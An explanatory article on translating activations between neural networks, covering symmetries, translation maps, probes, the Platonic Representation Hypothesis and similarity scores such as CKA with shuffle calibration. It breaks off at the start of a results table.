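# Can the representations of different neural networks be translated into one another? The empirical evidence

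## What it means to translate between two networks

A neural network turns an input, such as a photograph or a sentence, into an output by passing it through a series of layers. Each layer takes in a list of numbers and computes a new one. The list a layer produces for one input is called an activation, and each number in it belongs to one neuron. *Similarity of Neural Network Models* (Klabunde, Schumacher and colleagues, 2023) defines a layer's representation of a set of inputs as the table of their activations, with one row per input and one column per neuron.

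Training adjusts a network's weights, the numbers that determine what each layer computes, from random starting values. If two networks start from different values, the same photograph will usually produce different activations in each, even when both label it correctly. Translating between them means finding a translation map, a function that takes activations from one network and returns activations in the other's coordinates. People who study the internals of networks mostly fit their tools to one network at a time, and a good map would let them reuse a tool on another network. But a map can do well on a task and still lose much of the information in the activations.

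For example, suppose network A processes photographs of pets, and each activation consists of two numbers. The first is 1 for a cat and −1 for a dog, and the second is 1 for indoors and −1 for outdoors. Network B stores the same information, but its activations are rotated by 45 degrees relative to A's.

| Photograph | Network A | Network B |
|---|---|---|
| Indoor cat | (1, 1) | (0, 1.41) |
| Outdoor cat | (1, −1) | (1.41, 0) |
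| Indoor dog | (−1, 1) | (−1.41, 0) |
| Outdoor dog | (−1, −1) | (0, −1.41) |

Reading B's first number like A's, with positive meaning cat, gives the right answer for outdoor cats and indoor dogs but an uninformative zero for indoor cats and outdoor dogs. B still encodes both the animal and the setting. Adding its two numbers and dividing by 1.41 recovers the animal, and subtracting the first from the second and dividing by 1.41 recovers the setting.

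### Why identical behaviour allows different coordinates

Some differences between networks don't affect what they compute. *Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces* (Zhao, Walters and Yu, 2025) gives the simplest example. Swapping two neurons in a hidden layer, along with their incoming and outgoing weights, changes the order of the network's numbers, but the network still computes exactly the same function.

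Transformers, the design behind current language models, allow much more than reordering. Each layer reads from and adds to a running vector called the residual stream. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) explain in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* that the stream is the sum of the input's initial encoding and the outputs of all earlier layers. That sum doesn't single out individual coordinates, so one could rotate the stream, rotate every matrix that reads from or writes to it to match, and leave the model's behaviour unchanged.

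*SliceGPT* (Ashkboos, Gennari do Nascimento and colleagues, 2024) proves that a model's stream can be rotated without changing its predictions. Let Q be a rotation matrix, so that QQᵀ is the identity matrix. Multiplying the initial encoding by Q turns the stream x into xQ. Between layers, the model divides the stream by its length, which rotation doesn't change. Replacing each matrix W that reads from the stream with QᵀW means the layer receives xQQᵀW, which is xW, as before. Replacing each matrix V that writes to the stream with VQ rotates whatever the layer adds. Multiplying by Qᵀ at the output then undoes the rotation, so the predictions are the same. Models that also subtract the mean between layers need a conversion first, which doesn't affect their output either. *Independence Tests for Language Models* (2025) contains a theorem to the same effect, which implies that a rotated copy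 of a model can generally go undetected.

This freedom is more limited in the many layers that apply ReLU, which replaces each negative number with zero, one neuron at a time. In *On the Symmetries of Deep Learning Models and their Internal Representations*, Godfrey, Brown and colleagues (2022) show that the only invertible linear changes of coordinates compatible with ReLU are reordering the neurons and multiplying each by a positive number. They checked this on a small image classifier with about 87% accuracy by transforming one layer, freezing the network up to that point, and retraining the rest. Reordering and rescaling the neurons reduced accuracy significantly less than a random rotation did.

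Anthropic's *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream* found that individual coordinates of the residual stream have some special significance in practice, although the theory implies that the axes are arbitrary. The provisional explanation is Adam, a common training algorithm that adjusts its step size separately for each coordinate.

The proofs concern what can happen, but separately trained networks need not end up as exact rotated copies, so experiments are needed to find out how they differ in practice. In *Polymorphism Is Rotation*, McCann (2026) compared nine training runs of Pythia-70m, a small open language model, using sparse autoencoders, which are networks trained to rewrite activations as a sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary. An autoencoder trained on one run reconstructed another run's activations worse than a constant guess at their average.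 After McCann fitted a single rotation to one batch of activations and applied it, the autoencoder came within 0.025 of its score on its own run, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is the constant guess. So most of the difference between these runs, as measured by the autoencoder, was a change of coordinates. The models have only 70 million parameters, though, and McCann leaves open whether models with more than ten billion behave the same way.

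### Strict maps and free maps

The strictest translation map only relabels neurons. It reorders the columns of a representation and does nothing else.

A rotation can also mix neurons, but it preserves all distances and angles between activations. Rotations here include reflections, and the technical name for such a map is an orthogonal Procrustes map. If X and Y are two networks' representations of the same inputs, fitting a rotation means finding the matrix Q that minimizes the squared difference between XQ and Y, subject to QᵀQ being the identity.

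A linear map does not have that restriction. It can be any matrix, so it may stretch some directions and collapse others to zero, and it generally changes distances and angles. An affine map is a linear map plus a constant vector. A nonlinear map, often a small neural network, can also bend the space.

A map with enough freedom will fit anything. For activations of 512 numbers, the width of Pythia-70m's residual stream, a rotation has 130,816 independently adjustable quantities, a linear map has 262,144, and a nonlinear map can have any number. If a researcher fits a linear map between two such layers using only 100 inputs, each number in the output has 512 adjustable weights and only 100 equations to constrain them. The fit will almost always be perfect, even if the target is random noise. Checking the map on inputs kept out of the fit exposes this particular failure. Klabunde and colleagues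 report an objection of this kind to similarity measures that ignore every invertible linear change. When there are more neurons than inputs, such measures count all representations of full rank as equivalent.

The problem is worse for nonlinear maps. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) studied maps from a network to an algorithm, rather than to another network. They scored a map by swapping parts of the network's internal state between inputs and checking whether the output changed as it would under the algorithm. They proved that, under fairly weak assumptions, unrestricted maps can match any network to any algorithm. In one experiment, their maps scored 100% on a task that involved completing a sentence with the right one of two names, even though the language models still had their random starting weights and could not do the task.

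In the pet example, suppose an untrained network C assigns the four kinds of photograph to four arbitrary points. As long as the points are distinct, a flexible enough map can send each to its counterpart in A. The translation then gets both the animal and the setting right every time, but because of the map rather than anything C has learned. A rotation could not do this unless C's four points already formed a square like A's, so success with a rotation is much better evidence about C.

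Allowing only simple maps is also risky. Two networks might hold the same content in forms that only a nonlinear map connects, and a researcher who allowed only rotations would miss it. Sutter and colleagues conclude that there is no principled way to balance a map's complexity against its accuracy without some assumption about how networks encode information. A sensible working rule is to look for the strictest map that works and to be suspicious of results that need a very flexible one.

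### Probes, steering vectors and the kinds of evidence

A probe is a simple classifier that reads a property off a network's activations. The usual linear probe compares a weighted sum of the neurons with a threshold. In network A, "is the first number above zero?" is a perfect probe for cats. Like a flexible map, a flexible probe might learn the task itself instead of reading the answer off the activations. *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) proposed checking for this by giving the probe a second task with random labels. The activations don't encode these labels, so the probe can only learn them by itself. On part-of-speech tagging, linear probes were about as accurate as more complex ones and had a wider gap in accuracy between the real task and the random one.

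Unlike a probe, which only reads activations, a steering vector is a direction added to them to push the output toward a concept. Adding (2, 0) in network A turns the activations for an indoor dog into those for an indoor cat. In network B, the same change requires adding (1.41, 1.41), so anyone who wants to reuse A's steering vector in B has to translate it first.

Evidence on whether translation works comes from three kinds of experiment. Researchers can score how alike two representations are without building a map. CKA, for instance, compares the two networks' tables of similarities between inputs. They can also fit a map from one network to the other and measure how closely its output matches the second network's activations. Or they can swap parts of the networks, as in stitching, which feeds the output of one network's early layers into another's late layers through a small trained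 connector.

These methods can disagree about the same pair of networks. A score misses any difference that its formula ignores, and CKA ignores rotations and overall scale. The score for a fitted map depends on which network is used to predict the other, as *Generalized Shape Metrics on Neural Representations* (Williams, Kornblith and colleagues, 2021) points out for linear regression. If a network D stored only the animal, A would predict D perfectly, but D would account for only half of the variation in A. A swap comes closest to showing that the receiving network can use what arrives, but the connector's flexibility may also contribute to the result.

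### Four tests of preserved meaning

A translation that preserves meaning should pass four tests. The translated state should pick out the same inputs as the original. Inputs whose activations were close together before translation should still be close together afterwards. The translated state should have the same effect on the output as the original. These three properties should also hold on inputs unlike those used to fit the translation.

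In the pet example, the rotation from B back to A passes this test. A different linear map could recover the animal from B's two numbers but replace the setting with zero. It would send all cats to (1, 0) and all dogs to (−1, 0), whether they were indoors or outdoors. A probe could still tell cats from dogs with 100% accuracy, but with equally many indoor and outdoor photographs, no probe could exceed 50% accuracy on the setting. The map preserves performance on cat versus dog without preserving meaning, and the loss can't be detected from the cat-versus-dog score alone.

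Testing more properties would catch that map but could miss a gentler one that keeps both facts and shrinks differences in setting to a tenth of their size. Probes fitted to the result still recover the animal and the setting perfectly, but the neighbours have changed. In A, an indoor cat is at a distance of 2 from both an outdoor cat and an indoor dog. After the gentler map, the outdoor cat is only 0.2 away, while the dog is still at 2. A search for the photographs most similar to an indoor cat would now rank outdoor cats well ahead of indoor dogs, which it would not have done before.

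Probes and comparisons of neighbours don't show how the translated state affects the receiving network. Suppose A's later layers use the setting to write a caption. If they receive the version with the zero, the caption cannot reflect where the animal is. The shrunken version keeps that information at a tenth of its usual strength, and one has to run the network to find out whether those layers still produce the right caption. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) make the related point in *Understanding AI from the Inside* that a probe can succeed on information that later layers never use, such as a leftover from earlier processing.

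Klabunde and colleagues warn that two models may agree on a set of inputs only because those inputs are easy, and that inputs from outside the usual range tend to amplify the differences. Fitting a translation map on a biased set of photographs causes a similar problem. If the photographs show only indoor cats and outdoor dogs, they sit at (0, 1.41) and (0, −1.41) in B. B's first number is then always zero, so the data can't determine how the map should use it. One linear map that fits perfectly divides B's second number by 1.41 and uses the result for both the animal and the setting. It translates an outdoor cat to (0, 0), which is neither a cat nor a dog. Restricting the map to rotations helps because fewer maps then fit the data. Without reflections, only the correct rotation fits the two points. If reflections are allowed, a second map fits equally well but turns every outdoor cat into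 an indoor dog.

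## The view that networks converge on one representation of the world

The most optimistic view of translation is that capable networks end up with nearly the same representation, whatever data they learned from. In the best-known version of this view, *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) hypothesized that networks trained on different data, with different objectives, are converging on "a shared statistical model of reality". The name comes from Plato's allegory of the cave, whose prisoners see only the shadows of objects. A photograph of an apple and the word "apple" are like two shadows of the same object, and a network that learns enough from either images or text should recover something about the object itself.

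The definitions behind this claim are narrower than its name suggests. A statistical model of reality is a model of which events happen and which happen together. Two representations count as the same if they have the same kernel, which is the table of inner products between the activations for every pair of inputs. The inner product of two activations is the sum of the products of their corresponding numbers. In the earlier pet example, an indoor cat and an outdoor dog have an inner product of −2 in both network A and network B, and all the other entries in the two tables match too. If two networks have identical tables, some rotation turns one representation exactly into the other, so the representations can be translated into each other.

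Ramidi and Scharp (2026), in *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis*, argue that the Platonic hypothesis conflates five claims: that representations share a structure, that the shared part is growing, that it is accurate, that its accuracy is increasing, and that it captures the fundamental level of reality. They accept the first, reject the last and take no position on the other three. Translation between today's networks depends only on the first claim, while the second is relevant to whether translation will get easier.

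### Three reasons to expect convergence

Huh and colleagues first argue that networks converge as they are trained on more tasks, because each new task rules out some representations that were good enough before. A network that only has to tell cats from dogs can ignore the setting of a photograph, but one that also has to write captions can't. Predicting the next word of varied text amounts to many tasks, which would explain why general-purpose models are the ones that converge.

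Another reason to expect convergence is network size. If a training objective has one best representation, small networks may be unable to express it and may settle on different approximations, whereas larger networks can get close to it and therefore to each other. This argument holds only if there is a single best representation for the objective and, when networks have different objectives, if the best representations for those objectives are similar.

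Making networks larger could also make their representations less alike, since a larger network has more ways to produce the same outputs. Huh and colleagues think a bias towards simple solutions prevents this, and they suggest that the bias grows stronger as networks get bigger. Developers add part of the bias deliberately, for example by penalising large weights, and part of it comes from the training process itself.

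The simplicity bias may cause most of the convergence. *Proof of a perfect platonic representation hypothesis* (2025) analyses a simplified mathematical model in which separately trained networks converge perfectly. Most of the solutions with the lowest possible error do not share a representation. In the model, convergence comes entirely from the training algorithm's implicit preference among solutions that fit equally well. Real networks may differ, but the result shows that networks can do a task as well as possible without sharing a representation.

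Some evidence also fits poorly with the argument from size. *Characterizing Universal Object Representations Across Vision Models* (Hebart, 2026) broke down the similarity tables of 162 vision models into a small set of dimensions and estimated how often each one reappeared in other models. The recurring dimensions were easier to interpret and had more to do with what a picture shows. But neither model size nor performance explained why they emerged, nor did differences in architecture, objective or training data.

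### How images and text could lead to the same table

The three reasons do not specify what networks would converge on. Huh and colleagues propose one candidate, a table of how often events occur together. They prove that certain learners would recover this table in an idealised world.

That world is a sequence of separate events, each with one image and one piece of text that no other event shares. One network learns from the images through a form of contrastive learning. It receives pairs of images, half from nearby moments and half from moments picked at random, and is trained to distinguish the two kinds. The inner product of the two images' activations is the network's estimate of the log odds that the pair came from nearby moments.

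Suppose that 10% of events are red and 10% are orange, and that in 3% of nearby pairs the first event is red and the second is orange. Random pairs would show that combination only 1% of the time. Among 1,000 nearby pairs and 1,000 random ones, the network will therefore meet it about 30 times in the first group and 10 times in the second. The best estimate is odds of 3 to 1 that such a pair is a nearby one, so the inner product for red and orange should be log 3, or about 1.1. If red and blue turn up together only half as often as chance would predict, theirs should be log 0.5, or about −0.7. In general, the ideal learner satisfies

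⟨f(a), f(b)⟩ = log [ P(a, b) / (P(a) P(b)) ] + c

where f(a) is the activation for a, P(a, b) is the share of nearby pairs made up of a and b, and P(a) and P(b) are how common each is overall. The logarithm is the pointwise mutual information of the two events. The constant c depends on the mix of nearby and random pairs, and is zero when the mix is half and half.

A second network is trained on the same task with text, so its input contains the words "red" and "orange" but no colours. Since each event has exactly one image and one text, the words occur together as often as the images do, and the combination again appears 30 times against 10. The second network therefore learns the same table of inner products, so a rotation maps one network's representations onto the other's, even though neither was trained on the other's data.

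The proof assumes unlimited data and perfect training. It also requires that inner products can reproduce the table of co-occurrences, which holds under a condition that Huh and colleagues call somewhat strict. The most doubtful assumption is that events and observations match one to one, because a real caption leaves out most of what is in a photograph.

They also tested the idea on real colour data. They counted which pixel colours appeared within four pixels of each other in a collection of small photographs, and took the activations of two language models for sentences containing one of 20 colour words. Both sources gave roughly the same layout of colours, which resembled a standard map of how people perceive them. Colour is a favourable case, though, because it has few items and a simple structure.

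The proof does not cover language models that learn by predicting the next word. In *Proving and Improving the Platonic Representation Hypothesis with JEPAs*, Balestriero and LeCun (2026) prove a theorem that is closer to practice. JEPAs, or joint-embedding predictive architectures, learn to give two related inputs similar activations, while a second part of the objective stops them from giving every input the same activations. The theorem shows that JEPAs trained separately on images and on text learn the same representation up to a rotation if the related inputs are two observations of one scene, such as two captions by different people. This result is also idealised, since it assumes perfect training.

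If the related inputs are instead two parts of one observation, they share more than the scene, such as the lighting in two crops of a photograph or the author's word choice in two halves of a caption. The network may use some of its dimensions for these details, and no rotation can match those dimensions to anything in the other kind of data. Balestriero and LeCun show that next-word prediction is an example of this second case, since it relates the start of a document to its continuation. Their theory therefore predicts that language models will match vision models only partly.

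### The mutual nearest-neighbour score

To measure convergence, Huh and colleagues mostly compared neighbours instead of whole tables. Their mutual nearest-neighbour score is

score = (1/n) Σᵢ |S_A(i) ∩ S_B(i)| / k

where n is the number of inputs and S_A(i) is the set of the k inputs closest to input i in network A. For each input, one counts how many of its k nearest neighbours are the same in both networks and divides by k. The score is the average over all inputs.

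Suppose a vision model processes five pictures and a language model processes their captions, with k = 2. The vision model groups things largely by colour and the language model by use.

| Item | Nearest two, vision model | Nearest two, language model | Overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lemon | tennis ball, orange | orange, tennis ball | 2/2 |
| Orange | basketball, tennis ball | lemon, tennis ball | 1/2 |
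| Tennis ball | lemon, orange | basketball, hockey puck | 0/2 |
| Basketball | orange, tennis ball | tennis ball, hockey puck | 1/2 |
| Hockey puck | basketball, orange | basketball, tennis ball | 1/2 |

The score is 0.5, which is also what two models would average if they picked neighbours at random, because each item has only four possible neighbours. The chance score is much lower in larger sets. *Back into Plato's Cave* (Koepke, Zverev and colleagues, 2026) puts it at about 0.01 for 1,024 inputs and k = 10.

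The lemon gets the maximum score even though the two models rank its neighbours in opposite orders. The score also ignores the distances to the neighbours and everything about inputs outside the nearest k. Even a perfect score would not guarantee that a rotation maps one network's representations onto the other's, so the measurements test a weaker claim than the one in the proof.

### The 2024 experiments

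Huh and colleagues first compared 78 vision models. They tested each on 19 image classification tasks and counted a task as solved if the model reached at least 80% of the best performance on it. They then grouped the models by how many tasks they solved and measured how well those in each group agreed, using 1,000 photographs of places and k = 10. The models that solved more tasks agreed more with each other. However, 49 of the 78 were small networks of one design, nearly all trained on different image collections, some of them synthetic. Some of the disagreement among weak models may come from this unusual training data.

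Networks trained on similar photographs could also agree because they picked up the same quirks in them. The second experiment matters more because it compared vision models with language models, whose agreement is harder to explain that way. It used 1,024 Wikipedia images and their captions, again with k = 10. Vision models processed the images, and language models from three families (BLOOM, OpenLLaMA and LLaMA) processed the captions. For each pair of models, Huh and colleagues compared the layers and kept the highest score.

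The better a language model was at predicting text, the more closely its neighbours matched those of the vision models, and the relationship was roughly linear. The match was closest for CLIP, as one would expect of a vision model trained with captions. Language models that matched DINOv2, a vision model trained without captions or labels, more closely also did better on tests of common sense and mathematics.

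The highest score was only about 0.16. This is some 16 times the chance level, but an image and its caption still shared fewer than two of their ten nearest neighbours on average. Huh and colleagues leave open whether the remaining gap is noise or a sign of major differences. Newer language models have not closed the gap. On the same 1,024 pairs, Balestriero and LeCun measured 0.154 between DINOv2 and Qwen2.5-72B, a language model with 72 billion parameters. Their own text JEPA, with only 109 million parameters, reached 0.184 after training on related descriptions of scenes. This supports their theory that the choice of training pairs matters more than scale. It supports the original hypothesis less clearly, because knowing which descriptions go together presumably gives the model information about the world that ordinary text doesn't provide.

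The result depended heavily on the choice of score. When Huh and colleagues first used CKA, which compares the whole tables, they found only a very weak trend, even between models of the same kind. They argue that CKA is too strict, since the exact similarity between a network's representations of an orange and Bill Gates may not matter. That is reasonable if the aim is to find any common structure, but someone who wants to translate activations with a rotation can't ignore such pairs, because a rotation preserves every distance. When Huh and colleagues varied the number of neighbours in a related measure, the trend became clearer as the neighbourhoods shrank.

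Later work has disputed both kinds of score. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2026) found that correcting for chance largely removes the growth in CKA but not in neighbour overlap. But Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, attribute the CKA result to how the correction treats the choice of layers. Koepke and colleagues found that neighbour overlap drops steeply on collections of millions of images and captions.

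### Limits and disagreements

Huh and colleagues list several limits to their hypothesis. Some information exists in only one kind of data. Words may not convey what it is like to watch a total solar eclipse, and a photograph cannot easily convey a belief in freedom of speech. They suggest that the information two networks' inputs share limits how similar their representations can become. In line with this, the representations of language models matched those of vision models more closely when the captions were longer and more detailed. Specialised systems might not converge at all, because the best solution to a narrow task may be a shortcut that has little to do with the wider world. Researchers also tend to build systems that resemble human thinking and suit the available hardware, so some of the convergence may reflect these choices.

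In Quanta Magazine's *Distinct AI Models Seem To Converge On How They Encode Reality* (2026), Phillip Isola, the senior author of the hypothesis, says that half the community calls it obvious and the other half calls it obviously wrong. Alexei Efros, a computer vision researcher who advised three of its four authors, is doubtful. He notes that Wikipedia's images and captions contain very similar information by design, whereas most data has features that are hard to translate. Christopher Wolfram, who studies similarity between language models, questions how far results from one dataset generalise, and Jeff Clune doubts that any simple explanation will fit a system with a trillion parameters.

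Isola answers that science looks for universals, so the cases where models converge are more informative than the cases where they don't. He may be right if the goal is to explain how networks learn. But a translation map has to handle any input, so the cases where models don't converge are at least as important for translation.

Proponents have newer evidence that does not rely on similarity scores. Cheng, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested in *Plato's Key* whether one language model can use another's activations. For example, they took the first model's activation at "France", applied a rotation and a single change of scale, and substituted the result for the second model's activation at "Germany" in a prompt about Germany's capital. They counted the transfer as successful if the second model answered "Paris". The median success rate across 20 pairs of models was 41%, compared with 55% when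 they used the second model's own activation for "France". With random or shuffled rotations, the rate never exceeded 2.2%.

This is much stronger evidence for translation than a neighbour score of 0.16. Trask (2026), in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis has been Validated*, treats it as support for the whole hypothesis, which goes too far. All the models in the experiment were language models that probably shared much of their training text, so their agreement could just as easily reflect how people write as what the world is like. The test also covered only facts that both models in a pair already knew.

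### Whether matching geometry is matching content

Landau and Keren (2026), in *The Concept of Representation in ML*, object that matching geometry, however close, cannot establish what a network represents. Suppose that in a set of pet photographs, all the indoor pictures have warm lighting and all the outdoor ones have cold lighting. Network A's second number tracks the setting, while another network's tracks the lighting. Their tables for these photographs are identical, so their neighbour score is 1. But given a new photograph of a cat outdoors in warm sunset light, Network A places it with the outdoor cats and the other network places it with the indoor ones.

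More varied photographs would expose that difference, but Landau and Keren raise a harder problem from the philosopher Jerry Fodor. Suppose an activation in a network normally occurs for dogs, but a badly lit horse also triggers it. We could say that the network mistook the horse for a dog, or that the activation stands for "dog or badly lit horse" and the network made no mistake. We can't use correlations to choose between these descriptions, because both fit every case. Similarity tables contain only such correlations, so two networks could have matching tables even if nothing yet determined what either represents.

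Many philosophers answer Fodor by appealing to function: an activation represents dogs if the rest of the system uses it to deal with dogs. Some versions of this theory require an evolutionary history, which would exclude neural networks. Landau and Keren prefer the philosopher Nicholas Shea's version, in which learning and repeated success can also give a state its function. They criticize the step from convergence to claims about reality. They allow for a more modest reading, in which networks converge only on a shared statistical model of whatever generates their data, and the proof about co-occurrence requires only this modest reading.

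Ramidi and Scharp offer a partial reply. People write "mountain", "trail" and "camping" near each other because those things go together in their experience. The patterns in text and in photographs are therefore both effects of patterns in the world, so a match between them is not a coincidence. But their own example of dragons suggests a limit to this explanation. The English word "dragon" and its Portuguese equivalent have matching neighbours, such as the words for serpent and monster, although there are no dragons, so some of the shared structure must come from human culture.

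*Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?* (Williams, 2025) probably gives the best reply. Williams agrees that some structural correspondence can be found between almost any two things, but argues that a correspondence can give a state its content if the system uses it and succeeds because of it. For example, certain cells in a rat's brain have connections that mirror the layout of its surroundings. If the rat uses these cells to plan its routes, and the routes work because the connections match the layout, there is good reason to say that the cells represent places.

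On this account, the way to answer the objection is to test what a network does with a state, as Cheng and colleagues did. The second model's later layers used the imported activation to look up the capital of France. Because both models learned from text alone, the experiment can't show whether the activation represents the country or only the role of the word "France" in text. Balestriero and LeCun came closer to answering that question. They used a single linear map, close to a rotation, to connect image networks to a language model fine-tuned only on text, and the combination could caption photographs. The content of those captions had to come from the images, although the map was fitted on matched images and captions and had up to 1.9 million adjustable numbers.

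## The view that networks share relations between inputs but not distances

A more cautious view holds that networks agree on which inputs are alike but not on how alike they are. For example, two networks might both place a lemon closer to an orange than to a hockey puck, but the distance between the lemon and the orange might be twice as large in one network as in the other. If networks share only these relations, no distance-preserving map, such as a rotation, can translate accurately between them. A map that doesn't preserve distances could still place each input near the right neighbours.

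Supporters of this view argue that, among the scores cited as evidence of convergence, those that use every distance between inputs tend to rise with the size of the networks, whether or not the networks have learned anything in common.

### What RSA, CKA and canonical correlations measure

Representational similarity analysis (RSA), a method from neuroscience, correlates the distances between all pairs of inputs in one network with the corresponding distances in another. The usual version compares only the rankings of the distances, so it is unaffected by rotations, changes of scale and anything else that preserves their order.

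CKA, or centered kernel alignment, compares the networks' tables of inner products. Let X and Y be two representations of the same inputs, with the mean of each column subtracted. The linear version is

CKA(X, Y) = ‖XᵀY‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ ‖YᵀY‖)

where ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries. XᵀY has one entry for every pair of neurons with one neuron from each network, and the entry is far from zero if the two neurons vary together. The denominator keeps the result between 0 and 1. Unlike a rotation or a change of overall scale, stretching one direction more than another changes the score.

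Canonical correlation analysis, or CCA, finds the weighted sum of X's neurons and the weighted sum of Y's neurons that correlate most strongly. It then repeats this for further directions and averages the correlations. Applying any invertible linear change to X or Y, including stretching, leaves this average the same.

The choice of score matters even in the pet example, where network A's first number gives the animal and its second the setting. The table compares A with three altered copies of itself, using ordinary distances for RSA.

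| Altered copy of network A | CKA | RSA | CCA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rotated by 45 degrees | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Setting shrunk to a tenth | 0.714 | 0.866 | 1 |
| Setting removed | 0.707 | 0.5 | 1 |

CKA gives nearly the same score to a copy that encodes the setting faintly and one that has lost it, because it sums squared covariances and the directions that vary most dominate the sum. CCA is 1 even for the copy that has lost the setting, because its average covers only the one remaining direction.

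### Tests of the scores

CKA became popular largely because of a simple test by Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019) in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*. They trained ten image classifiers of the same design from different random starting values. For each layer of one network, they used a similarity score to find the closest match in another, and counted the match as correct if both layers were at the same depth. Linear CKA was correct 99.3% of the time, while scores based on canonical correlations were correct at most about 15% of the time.

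So CKA can identify corresponding layers in small networks of one design, but this doesn't establish whether networks with a high score also behave alike. Ding, Denain and Steinhardt (2021) examined that question in *Grounding Representation Similarity Through Statistical Testing*. They argued that a good score should respond to changes that affect what a network can do, and not to other changes. In one test they deleted the directions along which a language model's activations vary least, and CKA hardly changed until most of the directions were gone. CCA was too sensitive, and changed a lot when only the random starting values differed. An old measure, the distance that remains after fitting the best rotation, did surprisingly well.

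CKA can stay high when a network loses information, but Davari, Horoi and colleagues (2022) found in *Reliability of CKA as a Similarity Measure in Deep Learning* that it can also drop when no information is lost. Moving a group of activations away from the rest can change CKA a great deal while leaving the classes just as easy to separate. They also modified networks so that CKA changed while the networks' behaviour stayed nearly the same.

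Nobody has found a clear replacement. In the ReSi benchmark, Klabunde, Wald and colleagues (2025) used six tests to compare more than 20 similarity scores on vision, language and graph networks, and no score was best in every case.

The latest result is a proof. Xiong, Zavatone-Veth and colleagues (2026), in *Centered Kernel Distance*, show that CKA has no unbiased estimator, meaning no way of computing it from samples whose average over many samples always equals the true value. Their setting treats the neurons as well as the inputs as random samples from something larger. Suppose every neuron in one system responds to the inputs in the same way. In the other system, each neuron responds in that way with probability p and in an unrelated way otherwise. The true CKA is then

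p / √(2p² − 2p + 1)

The only information a sample gives about p is the number of neurons of the first type. That number follows a binomial distribution, so the average of any estimator is a polynomial in p. The true CKA isn't a polynomial in p, so no estimator's average can match it over any range of p. For example, if p is 0.5, the true CKA is about 0.71. With only one neuron recorded from the second system, the usual formula gives 1 half the time and 0 the other half, for an average of 0.5.

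The proof matters most for brain recordings, which capture only a small fraction of the neurons. It doesn't cover the case where every neuron can be read, as in an artificial network. As an alternative to CKA, Xiong and colleagues offer a squared distance between the two tables, which leaves out CKA's denominator and has an unbiased estimator. However, this distance depends on the overall scale of the activations.

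### Why unrelated networks can get high scores

In *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Gröger, Wen and Brbić identify two features of networks that raise similarity scores even when the representations are unrelated.

One factor that can raise a CKA score is width, the number of neurons in a layer. Suppose two networks have 1,000 neurons each and produce unrelated random numbers with a variance of 1 for 1,024 inputs. The covariance between a neuron in one network and a neuron in the other should be zero, but in a finite sample it will be slightly off. Its square averages about 1/1,024. CKA sums these squares over the million pairs of neurons, giving a numerator of about 980. On the same scale, the denominator is about 1,980, so the two unrelated networks score 0.49.

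An approximation by Xiong and colleagues gives a score of about d/(d + n) for unrelated random activations of width d on n inputs. In the vision and language experiment of Huh and colleagues, widths ranged from 0.19 to 8 times the number of inputs, so unrelated random activations of equal width would score between about 0.16 and 0.89. Width has a smaller effect on the scores of real activations, which vary mostly along far fewer directions than there are neurons. But it still makes wide networks look more alike than narrow ones.

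Whether 0.49 is too high depends on what the correct value is. Gröger and colleagues take it to be 0, because the two sets of numbers are independent. Xiong and colleagues take it to be 1 in the same case, because with unlimited neurons both systems would place every input equally far from every other, making their tables identical. Both positions are reasonable, but the first is more useful for translation. If all inputs are equally far apart in both networks, the tables match under any pairing of the inputs, so they cannot be used to work out which activation in one network corresponds to which in the other.

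The other feature is depth. Researchers usually don't know which layers of two networks correspond, so they compare every layer of one with every layer of the other and report the highest score. This takes 4 comparisons for two networks with 2 layers each and 16,384 for two networks with 128 layers each. Gröger and colleagues prove that the highest score is expected to exceed the chance average by at most an amount proportional to the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons. That limit is about 2.6 times as high for the deeper pair. In their simulations with unrelated layers, the highest CKA was systematically higher with 128 layers than with 2. Large language models tend to be both wider and deeper than small ones, so the two effects together can make scores rise with model size in a way that looks like convergence.

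The problem affects some scores more than others. The mutual nearest-neighbour score has a chance level of k/(n − 1) at any width, and RSA also stays near zero for unrelated representations. The average canonical correlation is most misleading when there are about as many neurons as inputs.

### How calibration by shuffling works

Gröger and colleagues correct for both effects with a procedure that works for any score with a known maximum. For a score whose maximum is 1, it has five steps:

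1. Compute the score for every pair of layers, one from each network, and keep the highest. Call it T.
2. Shuffle the inputs of the second network, so that each image now goes with the wrong caption. Use the same shuffle for all of that network's layers.
3. Compute the score for every pair of layers again and keep the highest.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 several hundred times, with a new shuffle each time. Sort the results together with T and find the value that 95% of them don't exceed. Call it τ.
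5. Report (T − τ) / (1 − τ), or zero if T is below τ.

Shuffling removes the link between the networks while leaving each network's own representation unchanged, including its width and any clusters. The highest scores after shuffling therefore show how high networks of these dimensions would score by chance.

For example, suppose a small language model and a vision model have a highest CKA of 0.60 and a threshold of 0.50. Their calibrated score is (0.60 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50) = 0.2. A larger language model reaches 0.70 with the same vision model, but its threshold is 0.625, so the calibrated score is (0.70 − 0.625) / (1 − 0.625) = 0.2. Calibration therefore removes the apparent improvement.

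Step 2 must use the same shuffle for all layers because neighbouring layers of a network resemble each other. Shuffling each layer separately would destroy that resemblance and give a wrong estimate of how high the best of many scores can get by chance. Calibrating each pair of layers separately and then taking the highest result wouldn't be enough either. When Gröger and colleagues tried this, the scores still rose with the number of layers.

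In simulations with unrelated data, the procedure falsely detected similarity in at most 5% of cases, as intended, and it still detected real similarity once the shared signal was strong enough. For real vision models of different widths, tested on the same 1,024 images, the threshold rose with the two models' combined width (correlation 0.88).

The shuffling method assumes that any pairing of the inputs would be equally likely if the networks were unrelated. When inputs come in groups, such as several frames from one video, the shuffles must preserve the grouping. Xiong and colleagues add that shuffling gives a score a sensible zero point but doesn't remove the bias from using only a sample of inputs or neurons.

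### What is left after calibration

Gröger and colleagues applied the procedure to Huh and colleagues' vision and language experiment. Their 12 language models and 17 vision models form 204 pairs. They computed how strongly each score correlated with the language models' ability, before and after calibration.

| Score | Before calibration | After calibration |
|---|---|---|
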